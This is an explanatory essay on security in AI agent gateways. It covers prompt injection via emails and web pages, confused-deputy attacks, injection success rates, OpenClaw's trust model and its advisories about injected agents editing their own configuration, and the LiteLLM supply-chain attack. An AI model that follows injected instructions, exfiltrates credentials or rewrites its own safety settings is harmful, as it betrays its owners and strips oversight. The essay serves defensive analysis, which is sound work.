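# Residual risk in AI agent gateways that must hold authority

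## What an agent gateway is and why it must hold authority

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling other software, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or place an order. An agent gateway is software that stands between an agent and the services it uses, and passes on, checks or performs the agent's requests. Brokers and proxies are kinds of gateway. The target service is the outside system on which an operation finally takes effect, such as a mail provider or a code host. The range of things an agent can reach this way has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which can make changes rather than only read.

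Target services require a credential, which is a secret or token (such as an API key) that the service accepts as proof of authority. When an agent gateway is in place, it usually holds this credential. The gateway may then carry out a manipulated request with the same authority it uses for legitimate ones. The design problem is how much of that misuse an engineer can prevent while keeping the gateway useful enough to justify having it.

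### One request, from user to mail service

Suppose a support worker has an agent read a complaint and draft an answer, then types "send this reply to the customer". The model turns the sentence into a structured call that contains the operation (send), the address, the conversation the reply belongs to and the text. The call contains no password. The gateway receives it, checks that this agent may ask for this operation, fetches the token for the support mailbox from its own store and adds it to the outgoing request. Adding the token is called credential injection. The mail provider's server verifies the token, checks that it permits sending, and delivers the message under the worker's name. The agent receives a confirmation that does not contain the token.

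Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who made the request, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that acts on it may be separate parties here. In an ordinary web application, by contrast, authorisation attaches to a logged-in user and a particular page or transaction. The mail server in the example receives a valid token and a message, but no information about the complaint, the draft or the instruction.

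Keeping the token away from the agent helps prevent leaks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent runs) cannot leak out of it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. But the agent still has authority, meaning the set of operations that a component can cause to happen, whether or not it is supposed to. Even though it cannot read the token, it can cause mail to be sent by asking the gateway to send it.

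What the gateway can do depends on the scope of its credentials, meaning the operations and resources they cover. A token for reading one mailbox cannot send from it. Some gateways narrow the scope further by token minting, using a powerful credential to issue a weaker one that expires soon. Scope also limits the blast radius, the most damage that one compromised component can do. A gateway with a token for every mailbox in a company has a large blast radius even if each agent may use only one mailbox.

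Now suppose the complaint contains a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to send the last fifty messages in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, this is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also uses the term agent hijacking when the text arrives in emails, websites or other outside data. Following an outside instruction is sometimes right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that says to bake at 350°F, which a user who asked for dinner wants the agent to follow. The paper defines an indirect injection as needing both an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task.

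The gateway could refuse any message to an address that is not already part of the conversation. The route to the outside address would then be a blocked path, which the system makes impossible as long as its stated assumptions hold (here, that every message goes through the check and that the check has no bug). But the hidden line might instead tell the agent to paste another client's order history into its reply to the customer. The gateway cannot refuse all replies to customers, because legitimate work depends on them. This route is therefore a mitigated path, where a designer can only make misuse rarer, smaller or easier to detect. Residual authority is the set of operations that a manipulated agent can still cause through the gateway after every check. Residual risk is a broader term for the likelihood and harm of the misuse that remains once the controls are in place, and it includes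 the possibility that someone compromises the gateway itself.

### The compiler and the billing file

Programmers met a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the standard account, describes events of about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which held the statistics file. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging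 output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, since users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. Blocking only the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen boolean operators.

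He preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and at the same time carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and for debugging output it would use whatever capability the user supplied. A user with no right to the billing file would have had none to supply. (Hardy was by then an architect at Key Logic, whose operating system rested on capabilities, so he had a stake in the moral of the story.)

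A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for a party that should not benefit from it. A gateway is an obvious candidate because it holds its own credentials and lets the requester name what to act on.

### Excess permission and misused permission

Siu and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition. They write R for the set of permissions in a system, so that a pair (a, b) in R means that a may access or influence b. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent acts on a target for which

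(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee bypasses the access rules just by asking.

This is a problem of excess permission, which a designer can often block outright with a lookup. Before each operation, the gateway checks whether the user could perform it directly, and refuses if not. Red Hat's credential gateway, for example, limits each request to what the user and the agent may both do. The lookup must run in ordinary code against trustworthy records. Siu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious document plants a false note in an agent's memory that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. An agent that relies on its memory for such facts will later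 give her access she isn't entitled to.

In the support mailbox example, the worker may read the mailbox and send from it, so (user, target) is in R, the same condition is false, and the request to put another client's order history into the reply passes. Siu and colleagues treat an agent's misuse of a permitted action as a separate problem, which they call capability misuse. Their example is a cooking assistant that looks up a user's medical records when asked for recipe ideas. They propose testing for misuse with a function H_a, which takes an action, the history so far and the user's objective, and returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it does not. An action is misuse if the agent has permission for it but H_a = 0. No table of permissions contains the value of H_a, because it is a judgement about meaning. Siu and colleagues present H_a as an oracle, a specification of what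 a perfect checker would return, and do not claim that anyone can build one.

The formal condition would cover this case if it were applied to the attacker instead of the user, but the gateway cannot tell which of them prompted a call. Whoever hid the line in the complaint has no right to the mailbox, so (attacker, target) ∉ R, and the case would resemble Tymshare's. Surapani and colleagues take roughly this view when they classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content borrows a human's authority. That seems right as a description, but the gateway cannot use it as a check. The call comes from the same agent in the same session on behalf of the same worker, whether the worker or the hidden line prompted it. Capabilities do not help the gateway distinguish the two either, since the worker has a right to the mailbox and has knowingly lent it to the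 agent.

### What could tell a good request from a bad one

A gateway with no authority is useless because it cannot send the reply. But someone can misuse any operation it performs on request unless there is a reliable way to tell bad requests from legitimate ones, and the wording of the request may not be enough. Siu and colleagues use the example of an instruction to delete the file with ID 13, which may be tidying up in one setting and sabotage in another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tension in agent design generally, where access to more sensitive data lets an agent handle harder tasks but also increases the damage a breach could do.

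So the argument depends on whether a reliable distinguishing mark exists. Destination is the easiest one to check. In the support case, checking it completely rules out sending to the outside address. The check doesn't help if the customer is the attacker, because the correct recipient and the malicious one are then the same person. Permitted destinations can also allow more than they appear to. Attackers got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, through a destination that had to stay open.

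The gateway can also inspect the arguments of a call, such as the amount, attachment, account, or text. Where only a few values are legitimate, it can reject all others, and a support gateway might forbid attachments entirely. Other cases are harder. Siu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and a recipe page that contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Paying with a saved card is part of the task, but the choice of card came from the page instead of the user. Kim and colleagues add attacks that involve no instruction, in which the attacker supplies a false value for, say, a financial parameter and the agent uses it during its normal work.

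The body of an email can't be checked against a list of permitted values, so a program has to read the text and judge it. Such programs help, but they can also interfere with the agent's ordinary work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, Siu and colleagues report that a detector of injected prompts cut successful attacks by 86% relative to no defence, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, its programming agent, blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the model does more than anyone asked.

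User approval is the traditional answer. Anthropic's usage data showed that people accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and posting the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had entered the prompt in good faith and would probably have approved the action if asked to confirm it.

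Provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, seems the most promising mark because it addresses the difference between the two requests. Surapani and colleagues want every authorisation decision to combine a graph of who delegated authority to whom with a graph of where the content came from. An inbox belongs in both, because the agent has a right to use it and it is full of text from outsiders. Since any reply to a customer depends on what the customer wrote, a rule against all outside influence would stop every reply. Siu and colleagues therefore allow an outside source to influence an action that serves the task, which again requires H_a and its judgement about meaning. They would also need a function that identifies which inputs caused a given action, which they describe as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Even a perfect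 record would not have helped the phished employee, who was an authenticated user.

None of these marks settles the case where the agent's reply includes the order history and goes to the customer who planted the request. The recipient is correct, the suspicious part is free text, a tired worker may approve it without checking, and the whole reply is based on outside content anyway. The designer could still remove the agent's ability to send messages and let it only save drafts, but then the worker would again have to check and send each one. A log may not help afterwards either. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned document has led an agent to send data out, the log just contains a successful, authorised call.

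### How often injection succeeds

Even the best models sometimes obey injected text, though the published rates are low. They are above zero on most tests. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in around 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives newer figures of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, against 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic had moved to a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks because its models had nearly exhausted the old one, so the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% does not mean that the newer model is weaker.

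A gateway's designer may not control which model connects to it, and models vary widely in safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from Gray Swan's public tracker of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same tracker.

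Failure rates also depend on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat and 3.77% of those that came through tools and outside content. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. For a browser without safeguards, Anthropic's Opus 5 system card lists attack success rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, all with extended thinking. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 0.93%, so a more capable model is not necessarily more robust.

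The best evidence for optimism is also a browser result. With Anthropic's safeguards on, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, a large improvement, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers look for scenarios that nobody tested. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a public competition in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

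Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. As a rough test of the independence assumption, the table compares published rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The oldest figures, for Claude Opus 4.5, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

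| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, reported | Repeated attempts, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |

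Every reported rate is lower than the prediction, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attempt while others give way early, so later attempts add less than the first ones. The 63% figure is therefore likely too high for a single mailbox. For an operator with many mailboxes, 1,000 attempts at 0.1% each still produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Correlation only affects whether the successes come singly or in clusters. Real mail may be easier or harder than the benchmark. But a thousand emails cost an attacker almost nothing, and a designer who picks the scope of the gateway's credential should expect that one of them will eventually reach the gateway as a well-formed request from the user's own agent.

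## OpenClaw: a personal assistant whose gateway can do almost anything its owner can

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through ordinary chat apps. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has collected more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub since its public release in November 2025. Unlike the designer of the support mailbox, who could start with one operation and carefully add others, an OpenClaw owner starts with an assistant that can do nearly everything the computer can, and then removes abilities.

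### One process with channels and devices attached

The gateway is a single long-running program on the owner's machine. It maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. When a message comes in, the gateway matches it to an agent and a conversation, passes it to a language model, carries out the tool calls the model returns, and sends back the answer. The owner can also pair other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes. The assistant can then use a paired phone's camera, screen and location, or run shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer directly) on a paired Mac.

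The OpenClaw documentation says the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, reach network services, and send messages to anyone if the owner has connected a channel. Shell access includes most of the rest, since a command can do whatever its operating-system account can do. In the default set-up for a single owner, commands run on the gateway's machine with no sandbox or approval prompt.

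Other defaults extend an agent's reach further. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with the message tool can send messages across conversations and providers. Something it reads on Discord could therefore lead it to send a message on WhatsApp. An agent outside a sandbox can read and search the transcripts of every other agent on the gateway. A scheduling tool creates jobs that keep running after the conversation that started them ends.

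In the mailbox example, credential injection kept the token out of the agent's reach. OpenClaw separates the agent from its credentials less strictly. The WhatsApp login and the keys for model providers sit in files under one directory in the owner's home folder, and an agent with an unsandboxed shell under the same account can presumably read them. The developers advise owners to keep secrets out of the files an agent can reach. A manipulated agent may therefore be able to use the credentials and also send them to someone else, who could then use them without the gateway.

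### Why owners want this much

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* is a security vendor's warning, but it also shows why people want the assistant. In one scenario, the owner asks it to research a topic on the web and turn the results into social media posts. The company warns that a page in the search results might contain an injection that makes the agent publish secrets. In another, the assistant reads the owner's Telegram messages and sends back a to-do list. The risk there is that it treats a link from a stranger the same way as a message from family. The access that creates these risks also makes the assistant useful, since it can't turn web research into posts without reading strangers' pages and publishing.

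A narrow credential would be enough for any one of these jobs. But the owner of a general assistant doesn't know what next month's jobs will be, and writing a new permission before each one may be as much work as doing the job. Restrictions therefore make the assistant less useful, and the SecureClaw project tries to measure by how much.

OpenClaw's developers call the software both a product and an experiment, and they write that no perfectly secure set-up exists. They advise owners to begin with the smallest access that works and widen it later, but the default for shell commands starts with wider access.

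### One gateway, one circle of trust

That default follows from the assumption in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* that each gateway serves one trust boundary, meaning one person or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the authority the owner has delegated to it. If twenty colleagues can message a bot in Slack and the bot can read the finance folder, all twenty can in effect read it too. Most of them would meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, which is that the agent is allowed to reach a target and the user is not. The gateway does not check each person's rights to the folder. OpenClaw relies on the owner to let in only people who are allowed to have everything the bot has.

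The gateway files each conversation under a label called a session key. It uses the key to route messages, not to check whether the sender is authorized. Security researchers sometimes misread the key's purpose and report its lack of protection between users as a flaw, but the developers reply that it was never meant to provide that protection. Protection comes from the login that admits a client to the gateway, and the trust model treats anyone with authenticated operator access as trusted within that gateway.

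Approval prompts are off by default because of the same assumption, that only the owner gives orders. In that case, a prompt would mostly make the owner confirm an order they have just given, and approval fatigue would soon make it less effective. Owners can turn prompts on. Each approval then covers one exact request and, if the gateway can identify it, one script file. The developers warn that this check does not cover every way a program can load more code. They intend it to guard against mistakes, not to stop a hostile user.

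All of this makes sense for a person giving orders to their own computer. The problem is that the agent also reads text its owner didn't write.

### Identity, then scope, then the model

OpenClaw's developers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the bot, then where it can act, and finally to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. They put identity first because, in their experience, most failures are ordinary cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

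Identity checks run in ordinary code, and their defaults are strict. On a regular machine, the gateway accepts connections only from that machine. Most channels send an unknown sender a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the bot ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The bot responds in a group chat only if the group is on a permitted list and, usually, only when someone mentions it by name. These checks block a stranger's direct messages as long as the channel identifies senders correctly and the owner approves only people they mean to. However, the container images (ready-made packages for servers) accept outside connections by default, and a few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace.

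An email from the same stranger still reaches the model when the owner asks the assistant to go through the inbox, because the request really is the owner's and so passes the identity check. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that content is a threat even when only the owner can message the bot. Scope is the next layer that ought to limit the damage. The owner can set it by choosing a tool profile, which OpenClaw's *Configuration* defines as a base list of permitted tools that further entries widen or narrow. But on a default installation the scope is more or less the whole machine, so the model, which was supposed to be the last layer, provides most of the protection against text in an email or a web page.

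HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* makes this criticism directly, and the first design fault it names is too much reliance on the model for security. The security firm used an injection to plant instructions that an OpenClaw agent kept following on a schedule. The criticism seems right about the defaults, but less so about a gateway whose owner has narrowed its scope.

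The project's guidance is not quite consistent here, since its page on injection calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer". The page cites figures that appear to come from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, in which hidden attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then warns that attackers who adapt have beaten published defences more than 80% of the time. The two positions are compatible if the model is the easiest part to upgrade but still the worst one to depend on.

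The software around the model matters as well. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) ran 205 test cases in 13 categories of attack on OpenClaw and five related products. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8.33% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw, a service built on the same framework. The model also made a difference. On OpenClaw, attempts to send data out succeeded in 20% of cases with Kimi K2.5 and in none with GPT-5.4-Mini. These percentages are rough because a category has only about 16 cases on average, and newer models have since replaced both. Even with GPT-5.4-Mini, 71.4% of the reconnaissance tests succeeded, in which the agent explores the system for an attacker. Reconnaissance commands are hard for either a model or a gateway to refuse because they look much like ordinary administration.

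### When an obeyed injection counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers publish a list of findings that they usually close without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass". For example, if instructions on a web page cause the agent to delete a folder, and the owner's settings let the agent delete folders, this attack on the owner doesn't count as a vulnerability in the software under this rule.

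There is a good case for the rule. A vulnerability is usually a place where software fails to meet a guarantee, and a developer can repair it by making the guarantee hold. Here the gateway worked as intended by carrying out what its configuration permits. No patch could distinguish the bad deletion from a good one without judging what the owner wanted. If every such report counted, the project would have an open vulnerability for each useful thing the agent can do, and could close them only by removing the features. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the critic veganmosfet (2026) describes taking control of a computer through an email to its OpenClaw agent, but concedes that the software "behaves as expected, designed and documented".

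One argument against closing the report as out of scope is that the folder is gone either way. Another is that the developers chose the defaults. An owner who installed OpenClaw and accepted them did not really choose to run commands without a sandbox or a prompt, so "the configuration permitted it" is a weaker defence for the developers than it would be for a vendor whose customer had switched the protections off. The classification also affects what owners can learn. An accepted vulnerability can get a public advisory, a severity rating and a version number from which owners can tell when they are safe, while a report closed as out of scope leaves them with general warnings.

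Some weaknesses could be repaired. veganmosfet proposed disabling plugins that do not ship with OpenClaw unless the owner turns them on, and passing email text to the model as tool output instead of as the user's words. Neither change would block injection, but both should make it rarer or less harmful.

The rule is useful for sorting bug reports but is a poor measure of risk. It defines a vulnerability as a hole in a blocked path. An injection that stays within the agent's permissions uses a mitigated path, and it can easily do an owner more harm than a bug does. The documentation warns about injection at length, so owners who read all of it are unlikely to mistake "not a vulnerability" for "not a danger", but many presumably don't.

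People also disagree about whether an attack crossed a boundary. Gong (2026), in *OpenClaw MEDIA*, reported that an ordinary member of a group chat could get the bot to post private files from the owner's machine, including a key for a model provider, even when the owner had denied the agent every tool. By Gong's account, the project shipped a fix on 23 March 2026 and closed the report as out of scope. If Gong's description is accurate, this was a policy bypass on the project's own terms. The developers might cite the principle that everyone who can message the bot shares its authority, but that principle concerns authority over tools, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has been denied all of them.

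### The agent that could edit its own rules

In one case, the developers did accept that an injected agent with a permitted tool had exposed a vulnerability. The tool, also named "gateway", could change the gateway's configuration, and only the owner's sessions could use it. Because an injected model might misuse the tool even in those sessions, a guard refused changes to any setting on a manually maintained list.

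GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), published on 25 April, names some of the settings the list had missed: the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the gateway's login and encryption, and file protections. A manipulated model could change these settings permanently. The developers rated the problem as medium and extended the list in version 2026.4.20.

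The longer list also failed, because the configuration schema (the full set of settings the software recognises) had grown to include settings the list did not cover, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May. A manipulated model could still change settings that affected command execution, network routing, the forwarding of credentials and the operator's policy controls, and its changes could survive a restart. This time the severity was high. In version 2026.4.23 the developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The new list covers some prompt and model settings and the rules on when the bot needs a mention, and the guard rejects changes to anything else.

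The version number suggests a release around 23 April, though that may not be exact, since Gong gives 23 March as the release day of version 2026.3.22. If the date is roughly right, the fix was available about twelve days before the advisory that explained it, and also before the April advisory. The April advisory named 2026.4.20 as the patched version, so an owner who updated only to that version still had the later flaw.

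A list of forbidden settings becomes less reliable over time because developers must remember to update it, elsewhere in the code, whenever they add a sensitive feature. If they forget, the agent can change the new setting, and because nothing breaks and no user complains, the mistake goes unnoticed until an attacker or a researcher finds it. If they forget to update a list of permitted settings, the gateway refuses a harmless change, and an annoyed owner reports it. Hardy had rejected a repair similar to the forbidden list for Tymshare's compiler.

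The omission mattered so much because the settings control what every later request can do. Most operations do limited harm each time an agent misuses them, such as sending one message or deleting one folder. If a manipulated agent can rewrite the checks, its residual authority expands to everything the software could permit. An attacker who succeeds once can then remove the prompt or restriction that might have stopped the next step. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes such a sequence in its investigation of OpenClaw. Researchers who had reached the configuration through another flaw could turn off user confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands on the host machine.

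OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* documents a later, stricter state in which the gateway tool has no action for writing configuration. The tool can still read the configuration, which may expose secrets, and start software updates that the owner has requested. Removing the write action is better than any list because it needs no updating, but it blocks only that route. Another advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database describes a client that lacked the administrator's permission to edit the configuration but could still change who was allowed to message the bot, through a chat command that did not check for that permission. The configuration is also a file in the owner's home folder, so an agent with an unsandboxed shell under the owner's account could apparently modify it, even though the trust model treats anyone who can do so as a trusted operator. The agent is prevented from changing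 policy only if the owner also restricts its shell and file access.

### What an owner can take away

Separate gateways help most when people share a machine or a service. If each person or customer has their own gateway, with its own credentials and preferably its own operating-system account, an attacker who messages one bot cannot use another's authority without breaking the isolation between them. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes an experimental tool that sets up one container for each customer, with separate state, credentials and network. This separation blocks attacks that cross from one owner to another, but an email that hijacks an owner's assistant can still do that owner as much harm as before.

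Operator roles provide a weaker separation within one gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a client with write scope can send messages and invoke tools, but only a client with admin scope can change the configuration. The owner can set up a named role to limit what a teammate's connection may do, but no such limit exists by default, and several of the gateway's web interfaces give full scope to any client that presents the shared password. *Operator scopes* describes scopes as guardrails among people who trust each other. Scopes offer little protection against prompt injection, because the hijacked request arrives in a session that the owner started.

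Sandboxing is the measure that most directly limits a hijacked agent. It runs commands off the host, so a malicious command cannot reach the owner's files or the gateway's configuration unless the owner has made them available inside the sandbox. By default, a sandboxed session also loses access to most other sessions, although unsandboxed agents can still read the sandboxed session's transcripts. Sandboxing doesn't stop the agent from sending a message through a tool the owner has left on.

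Owners can also have a reader agent without powerful tools summarise untrusted mail and pass the summary to the main agent, as the developers suggest. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the summary might still carry the attacker's instruction. The owner also has to restrict messaging between agents, because by default any agent can message any other.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, tested the effects of adding agents and controls to an OpenClaw-style system. A single agent was compromised with probability 0.24. With seven agents, and a rule that the system acts if any one of them proposes an action, the probability rose to 0.86, close to the 0.85 expected if each agent were compromised independently (1 − 0.76⁷). An owner who gives several agents their own shells faces much the same risk if the attacker's text reaches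 all of them. Policy checks and filters on execution lowered the probability of compromise by 0.10, while the score for useful work fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Such controls are worth having because they reduce useful work only slightly, but they leave most of the risk in place.

The strictest ready-made configuration in the documentation goes much further, denying shell commands, file tools and scheduling, and keeping the gateway on the local machine. This leaves mostly a messaging assistant, which the owner can confine to one provider or one conversation. A hijacked agent can then do far less. But the Telegram user who wants help with replies still needs an assistant that reads what strangers write and sends messages under the user's name. A stranger's text may therefore determine what one of those messages contains.

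## LiteLLM: what happens when the gateway's own software is compromised

An OpenClaw owner who restricts what an agent may do relies on the gateway to enforce those restrictions, which it will do only if it runs the code its developers wrote. In March 2026, and again in October, attackers published versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models, with their own code added.

### A key for every provider

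LiteLLM is open-source software from BerriAI that connects programs to language model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each provider has its own request format and issues its own keys, but LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models in a single format. It can also retry a failed request or send it to another deployment. Developers use it either as a library inside their own program or as a separate server, the LiteLLM proxy, which many programs and agents share.

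The proxy can switch to a second provider only if it already has a valid key for that provider, so it needs keys for every provider it might use, including those it rarely calls. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who point out that an attacker who compromises software in this position can collect the keys without breaking into any provider.

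Any program or agent with a key to the proxy can send it requests. The proxy's authority is narrower than an OpenClaw gateway's because its provider keys mostly let it run models and charge the account, and it can't delete the owner's folders. But every prompt and answer passes through it, so a compromised proxy could also read confidential text or alter an answer before an agent acts on it.

### From a security scanner to a poisoned package

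The March attack started with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. After an earlier breach, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once, so the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP changed Trivy's automated scanning component so that it stole secrets from the systems that ran it. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, and the altered component stole a token for publishing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

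On 24 March the attackers used this token to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both had malicious code in the file that runs the proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also had a start-up file that Python runs whenever it starts in the environment where LiteLLM is installed, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. The public source code did not change, so a developer inspecting it would not have found the malicious code.

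The malware searched for environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, often including its keys), cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. Datadog Security Labs reports that it also looked for cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes two further stages, in which the malware tried to spread through clusters of machines and left a backdoor for running more code later.

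Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to report the malware, after the package crashed his computer. A bug in the start-up file had created a fork bomb, a process that keeps launching copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. Without this bug, the malware would probably have stayed on PyPI for longer. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close the discussion.

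LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts for England's health service, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The longer period fits the other evidence better. In Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended, and LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 may be affected.

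### What the 500,000 counts

Many accounts of the attack give a figure of 500,000, but they disagree about what was counted. BleepingComputer, in an article that Fixed Intel reposted, cited unnamed sources who described about 500,000 "data exfils", many of them duplicates. It could not confirm the number but noted that VX-Underground, a group that collects malware, had reported a similar one. An exfil here is presumably one delivery of stolen data, and a single machine can make several. TechRadar, in *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details*, reported that as many as 500,000 people had downloaded the update. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, wrote of an estimated 500,000 corporate identities without giving a source for the estimate.

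A rough estimate from download counts suggests that 500,000 separate victims is unlikely. The malicious release in October was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly 100 minutes. At that rate, three hours would produce about 87,000 downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of victims, since one download can end up on many machines and one machine can download a package repeatedly, but 87,000 is far below 500,000.

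The origin of the other common figure, 300 GB of stolen data, is less clear. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes it as TeamPCP's trove of credentials, in an update on the group's whole campaign, which extended well beyond LiteLLM. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists LiteLLM among several altered tools, along with Trivy, the code scanner KICS and a software development kit from the telecoms company Telnyx. It gives no number of victims.

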